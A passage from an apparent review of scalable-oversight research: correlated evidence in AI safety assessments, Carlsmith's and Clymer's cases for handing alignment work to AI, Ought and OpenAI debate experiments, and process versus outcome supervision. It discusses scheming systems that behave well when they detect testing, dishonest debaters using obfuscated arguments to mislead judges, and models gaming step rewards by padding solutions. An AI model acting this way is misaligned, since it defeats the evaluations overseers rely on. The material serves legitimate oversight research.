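Combining findings can lead to a wrong judgement even when each finding is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example, without figures, of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. A simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

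Suppose that, when the assumption is true, a study gives a favourable result (one that points to safety) for 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. One favourable result then supports "safe" by 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. If the assumption is certain and the studies are otherwise independent, ten favourable results support "safe" by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at less than one in 59,000.

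Now suppose the assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and that in this case 90% of studies come out favourable for safe and unsafe systems alike. This might happen if all ten studies assume that the system can't tell when someone is testing it. An unsafe system that can tell would behave well in every one of them. The chance of ten favourable results is then:

- for a safe system, 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349;
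- for an unsafe system, 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.0697 ≈ 0.0697.

The combined evidence favours safety by only about 5 to 1 (0.349/0.0697). Someone who started with even odds should still put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in six.

More studies of the same kind hardly help. For *n* favourable studies the ratio is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/3ⁿ), which never reaches 5. The table compares this with a case where each study depends on a separate assumption that has its own 20% chance of being false:

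| Favourable studies | Assumption certain | Separate doubtful assumptions | One shared doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 45 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | About 2,000 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

Researchers would do better to test the assumption. If they could reduce the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the same ten studies would be worth about 50 to 1.

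The result depends heavily on how often studies come out favourable when the assumption is false. If each study then had only a 50% chance of a favourable result, ten in a row would be very unlikely. Getting them would suggest that the assumption is true, and the evidence would be worth about 1,400 to 1. The most dangerous shared assumptions are therefore the ones that, when false, make unsafe systems look safe.

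In practice, nobody has a full list of the assumptions that a body of research shares. Studies may have the same flaw because copies of one model wrote them, because the reviewers have the same biases, or because a whole field uses the same methods. Comparing studies two at a time can miss some links between their errors. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong exactly when one of them is wrong but not both. Any two of the three look unrelated, but if you know whether two are wrong, you can work out whether the third is.

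The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training on purpose, the conclusions of all the papers that ruled this out will no longer hold, all at the same time.

### Why splitting up the assessment may not be enough

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to breaking an overall safety assessment into checkable steps, although it seems well suited to this because it already consists of many separate findings.

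One problem is that some parts of a safety assessment still need difficult judgement. Suppose an experiment used a weak model trained to misbehave. Someone has to decide how relevant its results are to whether a much stronger agent is scheming. Amplification and debate rely on one person being able to answer each small question correctly, but experts may disagree about this one, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment.

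Their other objection is about how the parts are combined. In debate, the subclaims logically establish the main claim, but in a safety assessment each part yields a probability, and these probabilities don't determine the overall one. A checker who examines any one of the ten studies and allows for the doubtful assumption finds that it supports "safe" by 2.1 to 1. That figure is correct whether the studies share one doubtful assumption or each have their own, but the combined evidence is 400 times stronger if each has its own. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols aren't suitable for overall safety assessments.

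Prover-estimator debate partly helps with combining checked findings into an overall judgement, because the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. But its guarantee for honest provers requires a stable conclusion, and the theorem is practical only for a few subclaims at a time.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with what people can test

A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His optimism comes from sorting research by how people can evaluate it:

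- In "number go up" research, they check whether a clear measure has improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask vaguer questions, for example whether an experiment was useful, but new data and mathematics limit the answers they can defend.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue.

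Research doesn't belong in the last category just because its ideas are deep. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics.

People have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker record with conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. This research has an advantage over neuroscience because researchers can look inside an AI model, change it and repeat an experiment at computer speed. He therefore expects AI systems to be able to take over this empirical work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual work.

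To test an oversight method, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. They could then ask physicists from other fields to use the method while reproducing the results with the system's help. If the physicists succeed, the method has worked on research they couldn't have evaluated alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether the method helps these people notice them.

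Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones when no method of oversight is good enough. Researchers might train the system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The result would give some evidence about problems too hard for them to mark, provided the system isn't deliberately misleading them.

Carlsmith describes an overall safety assessment as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. It therefore doesn't fit comfortably into the part he expects to be easy. But his first goal is an AI researcher about as good as the best human experts, not a superintelligence, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching that goal won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test.

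Bowkis and colleagues think the empirical work also involves unreliable judgement, since someone has to decide what each test implies about a system's behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith answers that different interpretations often lead to different predictions, which researchers can test. That seems right for many questions about current models. It helps less with predicting what a system would do if it had a real opportunity to take over, because no safe test reproduces that situation.

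A reader of Carlsmith's essay worried that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating alignment. The reader argued that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue, or later by the production of chips and electricity, but only fallible people can judge alignment.

### Clymer's case for handing over the work

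In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer asks when human oversight stops making much difference to safety. He compares AI agents with the human researchers they would replace rather than with a perfect standard. People also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things they haven't read properly. In his view, handing the work over improves safety if the agents are both more capable than those people at everything the job requires and more trustworthy.

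Developers could test an agent's capability by removing the safety research of 2024 from its training data and seeing whether the agent rediscovers it. Clymer expected trust to be harder to establish than capability. His main argument is that an agent will probably continue to behave well if it behaves well in tests that resemble the real job and isn't hiding its aims to pass them.

A job equivalent to years of human work would take too long to rehearse. Clymer suggests that the agents could extend the tests as their tasks become harder. He compares their alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. He didn't know whether the comparison was right, but if it is, each generation could correct small errors before they built up, unlike in the calculation with a 5% risk at every step. This correction also requires that the agents don't all fail in the same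 way, since a bad idea could spread through a population of identical copies until none of them would object to it.

Another of his arguments relies directly on checkable parts. Under human supervision, an AI system would do the equivalent of years of research on whether to hand over. It would state the assumptions behind each claim and present the results so that a person can check each claim separately. People would read samples, ask whether the system had considered particular objections, and use automatic monitors to find suspicious passages. A separate team would test this process by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

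A reader of any one of the ten studies might see the doubtful assumption clearly stated, but would also need to know that the other nine studies depend on it.

Yudkowsky replied to Clymer by asking what simple principle would let people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones get an AI whose arguments they have reason to trust. He imagined a foundation that holds essay contests to find errors in its views on AI, but whose judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to be reassuring too.

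Clymer answered by proposing a chain of simulations, in which developers would first train an AI to imitate an expert working for three months. Several copies of that AI would together build and check a version that imitates six months of work, and each later version would double the time again. Each version would have to cope with only a small change. Another critic objected that some work has to happen in sequence, so many short efforts can't always replace a long one. The critic added that a system made of safe parts isn't necessarily safe, the problem that McCullough solved for one special class of machines.

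Clymer conceded that the chain was probably very inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He instead expected developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them for tasks without such answers, and to examine whether an agent responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. The critic asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to the others, and the exchange didn't settle this.

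One commenter pointed out that a kind, well-behaved musician who took charge of a country's economy might make terrible decisions without ever having faked kindness. This is close to the problem that Bowkis and colleagues later described. Clymer replied that developers would have to establish an agent's skill separately, which he had expected to be fairly straightforward. But if people systematically misjudge a task, they can't easily test whether an agent is good at it, so capability may be as hard to establish as trust.

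Developers can hand over some tasks to AI systems before others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses trusting AI systems fully on some tasks while keeping controls on others, and predicts that this will matter well before full deference.

### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering. One example is a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of claims with arrows showing which claims influence others, and with probabilities attached. For the ten studies, the diagram would have an arrow from the shared assumption to each study, and the calculation above would follow from it. But such a diagram includes only the links that someone has thought of.

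A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of their paper compared this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts modelled the correlations between loans but estimated them from a period when house prices had only risen. The error was in their choice of evidence, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

Fewer pieces of evidence would also make the links simpler. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose that agents instead produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the condensed version would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. People could check a few studies much more carefully than thousands. But the score measures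 agreement with the original research, so a condensed version of the ten studies could score perfectly and still depend on the same false assumption. Condensing them would help only if the closer reading led someone to question that assumption.

A third proposal is to train agents on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests to learn how to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of training that didn't carry over. His team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements, but when they later taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Newer models may carry lessons over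 more reliably, but Irving didn't think developers should count on it.

To find out which practice tasks work, researchers need hard problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest problems that experts can judge but other people can't, and research projects completed too recently to be in the model's training data. Carlsmith proposed similar tests. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing directly whether agents can forecast groups of related events, which would show how well the agents handle correlated evidence.

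In June 2026, Irving and Pfau helped launch Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate both theoretical and experimental research on alignment. Its founders see proofs and experiments as two different ways to catch false progress. A mistake would have to get past both, which is less likely if they don't share an assumption. The founders expect experiments to remain necessary because the proofs will be about simplified models of AI. They cite Bowkis and colleagues and say they aren't confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AIs don't scheme.

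### Replies from readers

An engineer who verifies systems such as self-driving cars thought Bowkis and colleagues had made the problem look broader than it is. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests have covered, and keep looking for ones they have missed. This turns part of a vague judgement about safety into something they can count. The engineer accepted that this method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence or show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

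Another reader thought the paper overstated the risk of overconfidence, because people will know that AI research contains errors, even if they don't know where, and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort, and decision makers would stay close to what they already believed.

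This kind of caution would help, but people would have to apply it to the evidence as a whole. Someone who halved the strength of each of the ten studies, from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, would still get about 58 to 1, when the evidence is worth only 5 to 1.

A third participant had been building tools to help people decide how much weight to give to agents' research. One prototype shows each result with its assumptions and data, so that if three projects use the same faulty dataset, a reader can see that all three are in doubt. It also lets readers repeat an analysis with one click. The participant hadn't yet found a version more useful than working with an agent in the usual way.

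## Experiments with people who see only part of the problem

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking, and Christiano suggested settling the question with experiments on simple tasks. Researchers at Ought and OpenAI ran such experiments between 2018 and 2020. AI systems couldn't yet reason well about open-ended questions, so people mostly served as the workers, the experts and the judges.

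### Programming in ten-minute shifts

*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought ran in the autumn of 2018. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who hadn't seen it before. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. In the relay, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

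The longest chain had 41 players, who together put in nearly seven hours. They made good progress but never reached the answer, probably because one wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end. Each player's ten minutes was too short to understand both the problem and the code. One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts and needing the whole shift to read it. The same player got furthest when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but finding a bug is rarely self-contained.

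It isn't clear that dividing the work caused the failures. Ought (2018) pointed out that some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and that people needed several attempts to get used to the format. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said the relay had settled little, because the result might be due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

Ought also had teams of seven to ten people split reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, into trees of subquestions. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a team at least one to two hours. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. Slowness alone wouldn't rule out amplification, which doesn't need efficient teamwork. But people could already answer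 these questions alone, so the trials couldn't show whether a group can answer questions that its members can't answer individually.

### From answering questions to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of judging answers. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and an expert or a model can produce the answer in whatever way works best.

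Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game about album reviews. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, read a whole review and give different answers to a question about it. The judge, who may read at most 650 characters, can ask up to six further questions before choosing an answer. The experts again give competing answers to each of these, and a new judge chooses between them. The experts can't invent quotations, so the judges can trust that any quoted text is in the review.

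Ought couldn't show that judges reliably picked the honest answer. It had hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but the strategies they found were mostly specific to this game. The trees of subquestions also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question.

### One step of an argument about a film

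Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used arguments with a fixed and much smaller structure. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert chose quotations from the review to rebut it.

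Each case came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and was told to assume the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review or the rest of the argument. At least four judges estimated how likely each step was to be valid, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

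Ought built 51 of these arguments and collected 2,722 judgements. It then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least four in five accepted claims true:

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

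Someone who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so the accuracy in the first row is no better than guessing. Accuracy is higher in the other two rows, mainly because judges could spot weak steps in the arguments for false claims. But depth 2 was not clearly better than depth 1, so the experiment didn't show that splitting an argument further helps.

The drawback was that only 10 of 24 true claims were accepted. Arguments at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average, and rejecting one step was enough to reject the whole argument. If verdicts on the steps were independent, this acceptance rate would correspond to judges passing each valid step about 81% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims with 20-step arguments would be accepted. More lenient judges would accept more true claims, but also more false ones.

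The accuracy figures are also sensitive to how Ought turned the judges' estimates into verdicts. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though the claims were about film reviews, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even when the claim was false. The best setting at depth 2 therefore used nearly the lowest estimate for each step, and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. Two other settings that Ought tried gave 59% and 55% correct verdicts. Ought picked the best settings after seeing the data, so 69% is optimistic. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of the small questions in alignment research too.

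### What the missing context hid

To understand the errors, Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and 12 true ones that had failed under one of the settings.

False claims could pass because a quotation looked convincing out of context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations came from a review that described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but no quotation of 200 characters could convey this. A judge with the whole review would have put the claim's probability below 10%, while the quotations alone could make the claim look more likely than not.

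In eight of the nine cases, judges also failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One argument was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad its political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and the second expert could rebut only with quotations, so could not point out that the subclaims together did not support the conclusion.

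True claims were harder to establish when the evidence was spread over a long passage. One review praises a film by describing its heroine's bad days: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence is strong evidence of the film's quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this sort contributed to six of the 12 rejections, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments played a substantial part in eight.

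Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words would help, but hadn't tested either. It also listed reasons not to generalise from the results. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and they chose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some judges at depth 2 could read more text than those at depth 1. The instructions changed slightly during the study. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, so some may have had more context than intended.

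### Physics debates and their changing rules

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues tested debate with people in the second half of 2019 and in 2020. Debaters who understood physics argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a typical puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level changes when the ice melts. The judges knew little physics. The researchers recruited some judges online. After getting careless verdicts, they accepted only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

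Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). The first debates, in free text, missed this target even when able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own.

The researchers responded with a stricter format in which each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate by judging the last and narrowest dispute.

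But short claims were easy to make ambiguous. In one puzzle about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The iceberg displaces more water only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but displacing more water would cause a spill only if it also includes the air. The debater could use whichever meaning defended the step being challenged.

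To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that is false under that meaning. If it doesn't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. AI models are simple to copy this way, but people can't be copied, so human debaters had to replay the debate when an answer surprised their opponent. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

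A dishonest debater could also make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. When each round had to be about a single claim, the honest side couldn't challenge what the claims implied together. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better given the claims, and debaters could dispute it like any other. Ought's experts had no such option in the case of the Chinese film.

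Another change dealt with debaters who stalled by repeatedly returning to the same question. Debaters now lost points each time they chose the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could regain those points by reaching it, but a dishonest one attacking a sound argument would keep losing them.

### Arguments that the new rules couldn't settle

These changes failed against obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Barnes encountered one while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther, and she couldn't find the wrong step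 in that argument.

The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway, but the judge would then have been comparing two whole arguments. The format was meant to let people decide one small claim in a field they don't understand.

Formal logic gives an exact recipe for building such arguments on purpose. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks an unrelated statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is false, it is the first, and if *A* is true, it is the second, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, which gives four assertions with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and still only one is false, so any given one is almost certainly true.

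Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments didn't look very different from these. Two arguments they wrote out for comparison each had about 30 claims when less than half complete. At the lowest level, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a claim was about 100% against 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge therefore often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

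They called the problem a "quantitative limitation" because debate may still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but the debaters' computing power limits how long a fragile argument can be. Yet experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they can't argue for in steps a layperson can check.

The evidence for this is thin relative to its influence on later theory. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can do this. They had written several such arguments and judged informally that the method worked, but hadn't systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws. A few examples are enough reason to take a strategy seriously, but not enough to estimate how often it would win. In 2025 Barnes added that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and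 could perhaps have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### Human studies since 2025

Newer experiments let people work with capable AI models, but most test only part of the idea. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a model's reasoning faster and more accurately in an interactive format than as ordinary text. This supports laying work out in steps, but it doesn't test whether people can judge a step in isolation, which was the difficult part for Ought's judges.

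*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) comes closer. Participants checked ten factual statements that a language model had split into smaller facts, with AI advice on each. In three tasks, one or two intermediate steps were wrong, so the researchers could study whether people trusted the right parts. But one of the researchers first discarded tasks that the model had split badly. Someone relying on an untrusted system would have to notice bad splits themselves.

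In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini splits a question into subtasks, answers each one and reports its confidence in each answer. People work on the subtasks where its confidence is lowest, and the model combines all the answers. This is a sensible way to save human effort if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. But it offers little protection against a model that is confidently wrong or dishonest, because the model chooses how to split the question, influences which subtasks people see and writes the final answer.

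Other studies test ways to help a judge who sees the whole question. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried two simple methods, one that showed people opposing arguments and one in which a model guided their research. Neither did better overall than letting people consult the model freely. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The team wrote in the paper's 2025 version that it knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges freely consulting a modern frontier model.

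That is a demanding comparison, because a model that is free to give its own answer is usually right. It is less informative about a model that misleads people on purpose. Carro and colleagues found a gain for debate, but they measured it against what the judges believed beforehand, which doesn't show how the judges would have done by consulting a model freely. Their questions also covered only ten discoveries, and a rise from about 51% to 58% on related subtopics could easily have been due to chance.

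### Fewer, longer and harder trials

In 2025 Barnes said she favoured experiments with well-trained judges who know more and engage deeply with each question. She also wanted researchers to ask whether a method gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

The two standards lead to different experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 55% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 375 independent verdicts in each group, so each task has to be short and cheap. But a run of 29 correct verdicts is good evidence that a method is right more than 90% of the time on questions of that kind, because a method that is right only 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of producing such a run. With only 29 questions, researchers could spend days on each one.

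The questions would have to be hard in the right way. A researcher who worked on prover-estimator debate agreed with Barnes and thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. One proposal is to ask whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach is more natural. Arguing about this is closer to giving research advice than to checking a calculation, and the textbook still supplies the right answer.

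Even an experiment that gave people days for each question would leave out much of what happens in research. An experimenter who needs an answer key has to choose questions that somebody has already answered, and usually knows in advance that they can be divided into parts. For the two-point gain in image classification, a short trial could measure how often people notice that a paper leaves out most of its training runs, but it couldn't easily measure whether they would think to ask for a check that wasn't on the list, such as whether the same photograph appears in both the training and the test images.

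## Experiments with models that are rewarded or checked step by step

Language models suit experiments on decomposition better than Ought's volunteers did, because they can write out their work line by line and work in ten-minute shifts without getting tired. During training, developers can reward a model for each good step (process supervision) or only for a correct result (outcome supervision). Once the model is in use, they can have other models check its steps, or give each step to a separate copy of the model. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on mathematics, where an answer key makes the results easy to score.

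### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it further on those that ended in the right number, regardless of the steps. In the process version, the model learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written.

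They measured two kinds of error. One was a wrong final answer. The other was a wrong step in a solution whose final answer was right, which people looked for in 200 solutions per model. Every model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and then chose one, either by majority vote or with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict whether a solution or step is good:

| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
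|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Written solutions, then rewards for each step | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

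The two kinds of training produced almost equally accurate final answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human writing, but the accuracy of the steps differed more. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was bad, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12. The wrong step doesn't matter to someone who only wants the number, but it does matter to someone who relies on the steps to decide whether to trust the number.

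The figures for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough.

More surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels learned to judge individual steps. It agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They add that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other areas a bad step can help, as when an assistant manipulates its users in a way that may raise the satisfaction they report.

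The scores were also useful for choosing which problems to skip. When the model trained on written solutions could skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Skipping helped the outcome-trained model less. But on a different set of problems, every model failed 60% to 70% of the time, and the type of supervision made no visible difference.

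In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision, using harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labelled about 800,000 steps, some 80 times as many as in the DeepMind study. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. But the scores were used only to choose among finished solutions, which is an easier test of a reward model than training another model to score well with it.

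### Why developers went back to rewarding results

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to reason almost entirely from outcomes. DeepSeek used simple rules to compare its final answers with an answer key or run its code, and gave a further reward for the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition, while a non-reasoning model built on the same base solved 39.2%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, notes that DeepSeek used learned reward models for R1 only in the last stage, after the model could already reason.

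The developers had tried step rewards early on and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The judge also needs retraining, which complicates the process.

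Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about what makes a step correct. Suppose a ten-step solution has a wrong figure in step 3, and the seven later steps follow correctly from that figure. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, so only step 3 is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics, also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, so steps 3 to 10 are all wrong. The first definition lets different people check different steps, since each person can take the earlier steps as given. But seven useless steps earn rewards under that definition, and the combination rule has to reject the whole solution because of step 3.

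Labels are also expensive, so researchers often have a model produce them. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution eight times from a given step. If six continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Because the scores depend only on final answers, this kind of process supervision is a form of outcome supervision applied to each step. The scores are noisy. A step with a true success rate of 50% will typically score about 18 percentage points too high or too low. They also estimate the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a correct step may score badly if the rest of the problem is hard.

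Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final rewards needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward for each step, if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. This holds even though a single reward at the end doesn't reveal which steps earned it. The amount of extra data can still be large in practice, but it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their theorem is about how quickly a system learns to earn a given total reward. It doesn't show that the steps can be relied on, because the solution with two days in a day earns the full reward for its final answer.

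### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found a simple way in which models exploit step rewards. The models learned to add steps that were correct but unnecessary, because each one earned a little more. How well this works depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose that four steps of a solution score 0.9, a fifth is wrong and scores 0.1, and the model adds ten trivial steps that score 1 each:

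| Rule for scoring the solution | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision* uses the lowest step score, which padding can't raise. But this method, like the strict rule in Ought's experiment with film reviews, tends to reject correct solutions that are long. Gao and colleagues instead capped the reward for a good step, or rewarded only the difference between neighbouring scores, so that the middle terms cancel and extra steps add nothing to the total.

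These rules stop padding but not other ways of exploiting the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit any systematic flaw in the reward model without reasoning better. Such flaws are likely on difficult problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which existing step reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in the standard collections, and did worse than general language models simply asked to criticise each step.

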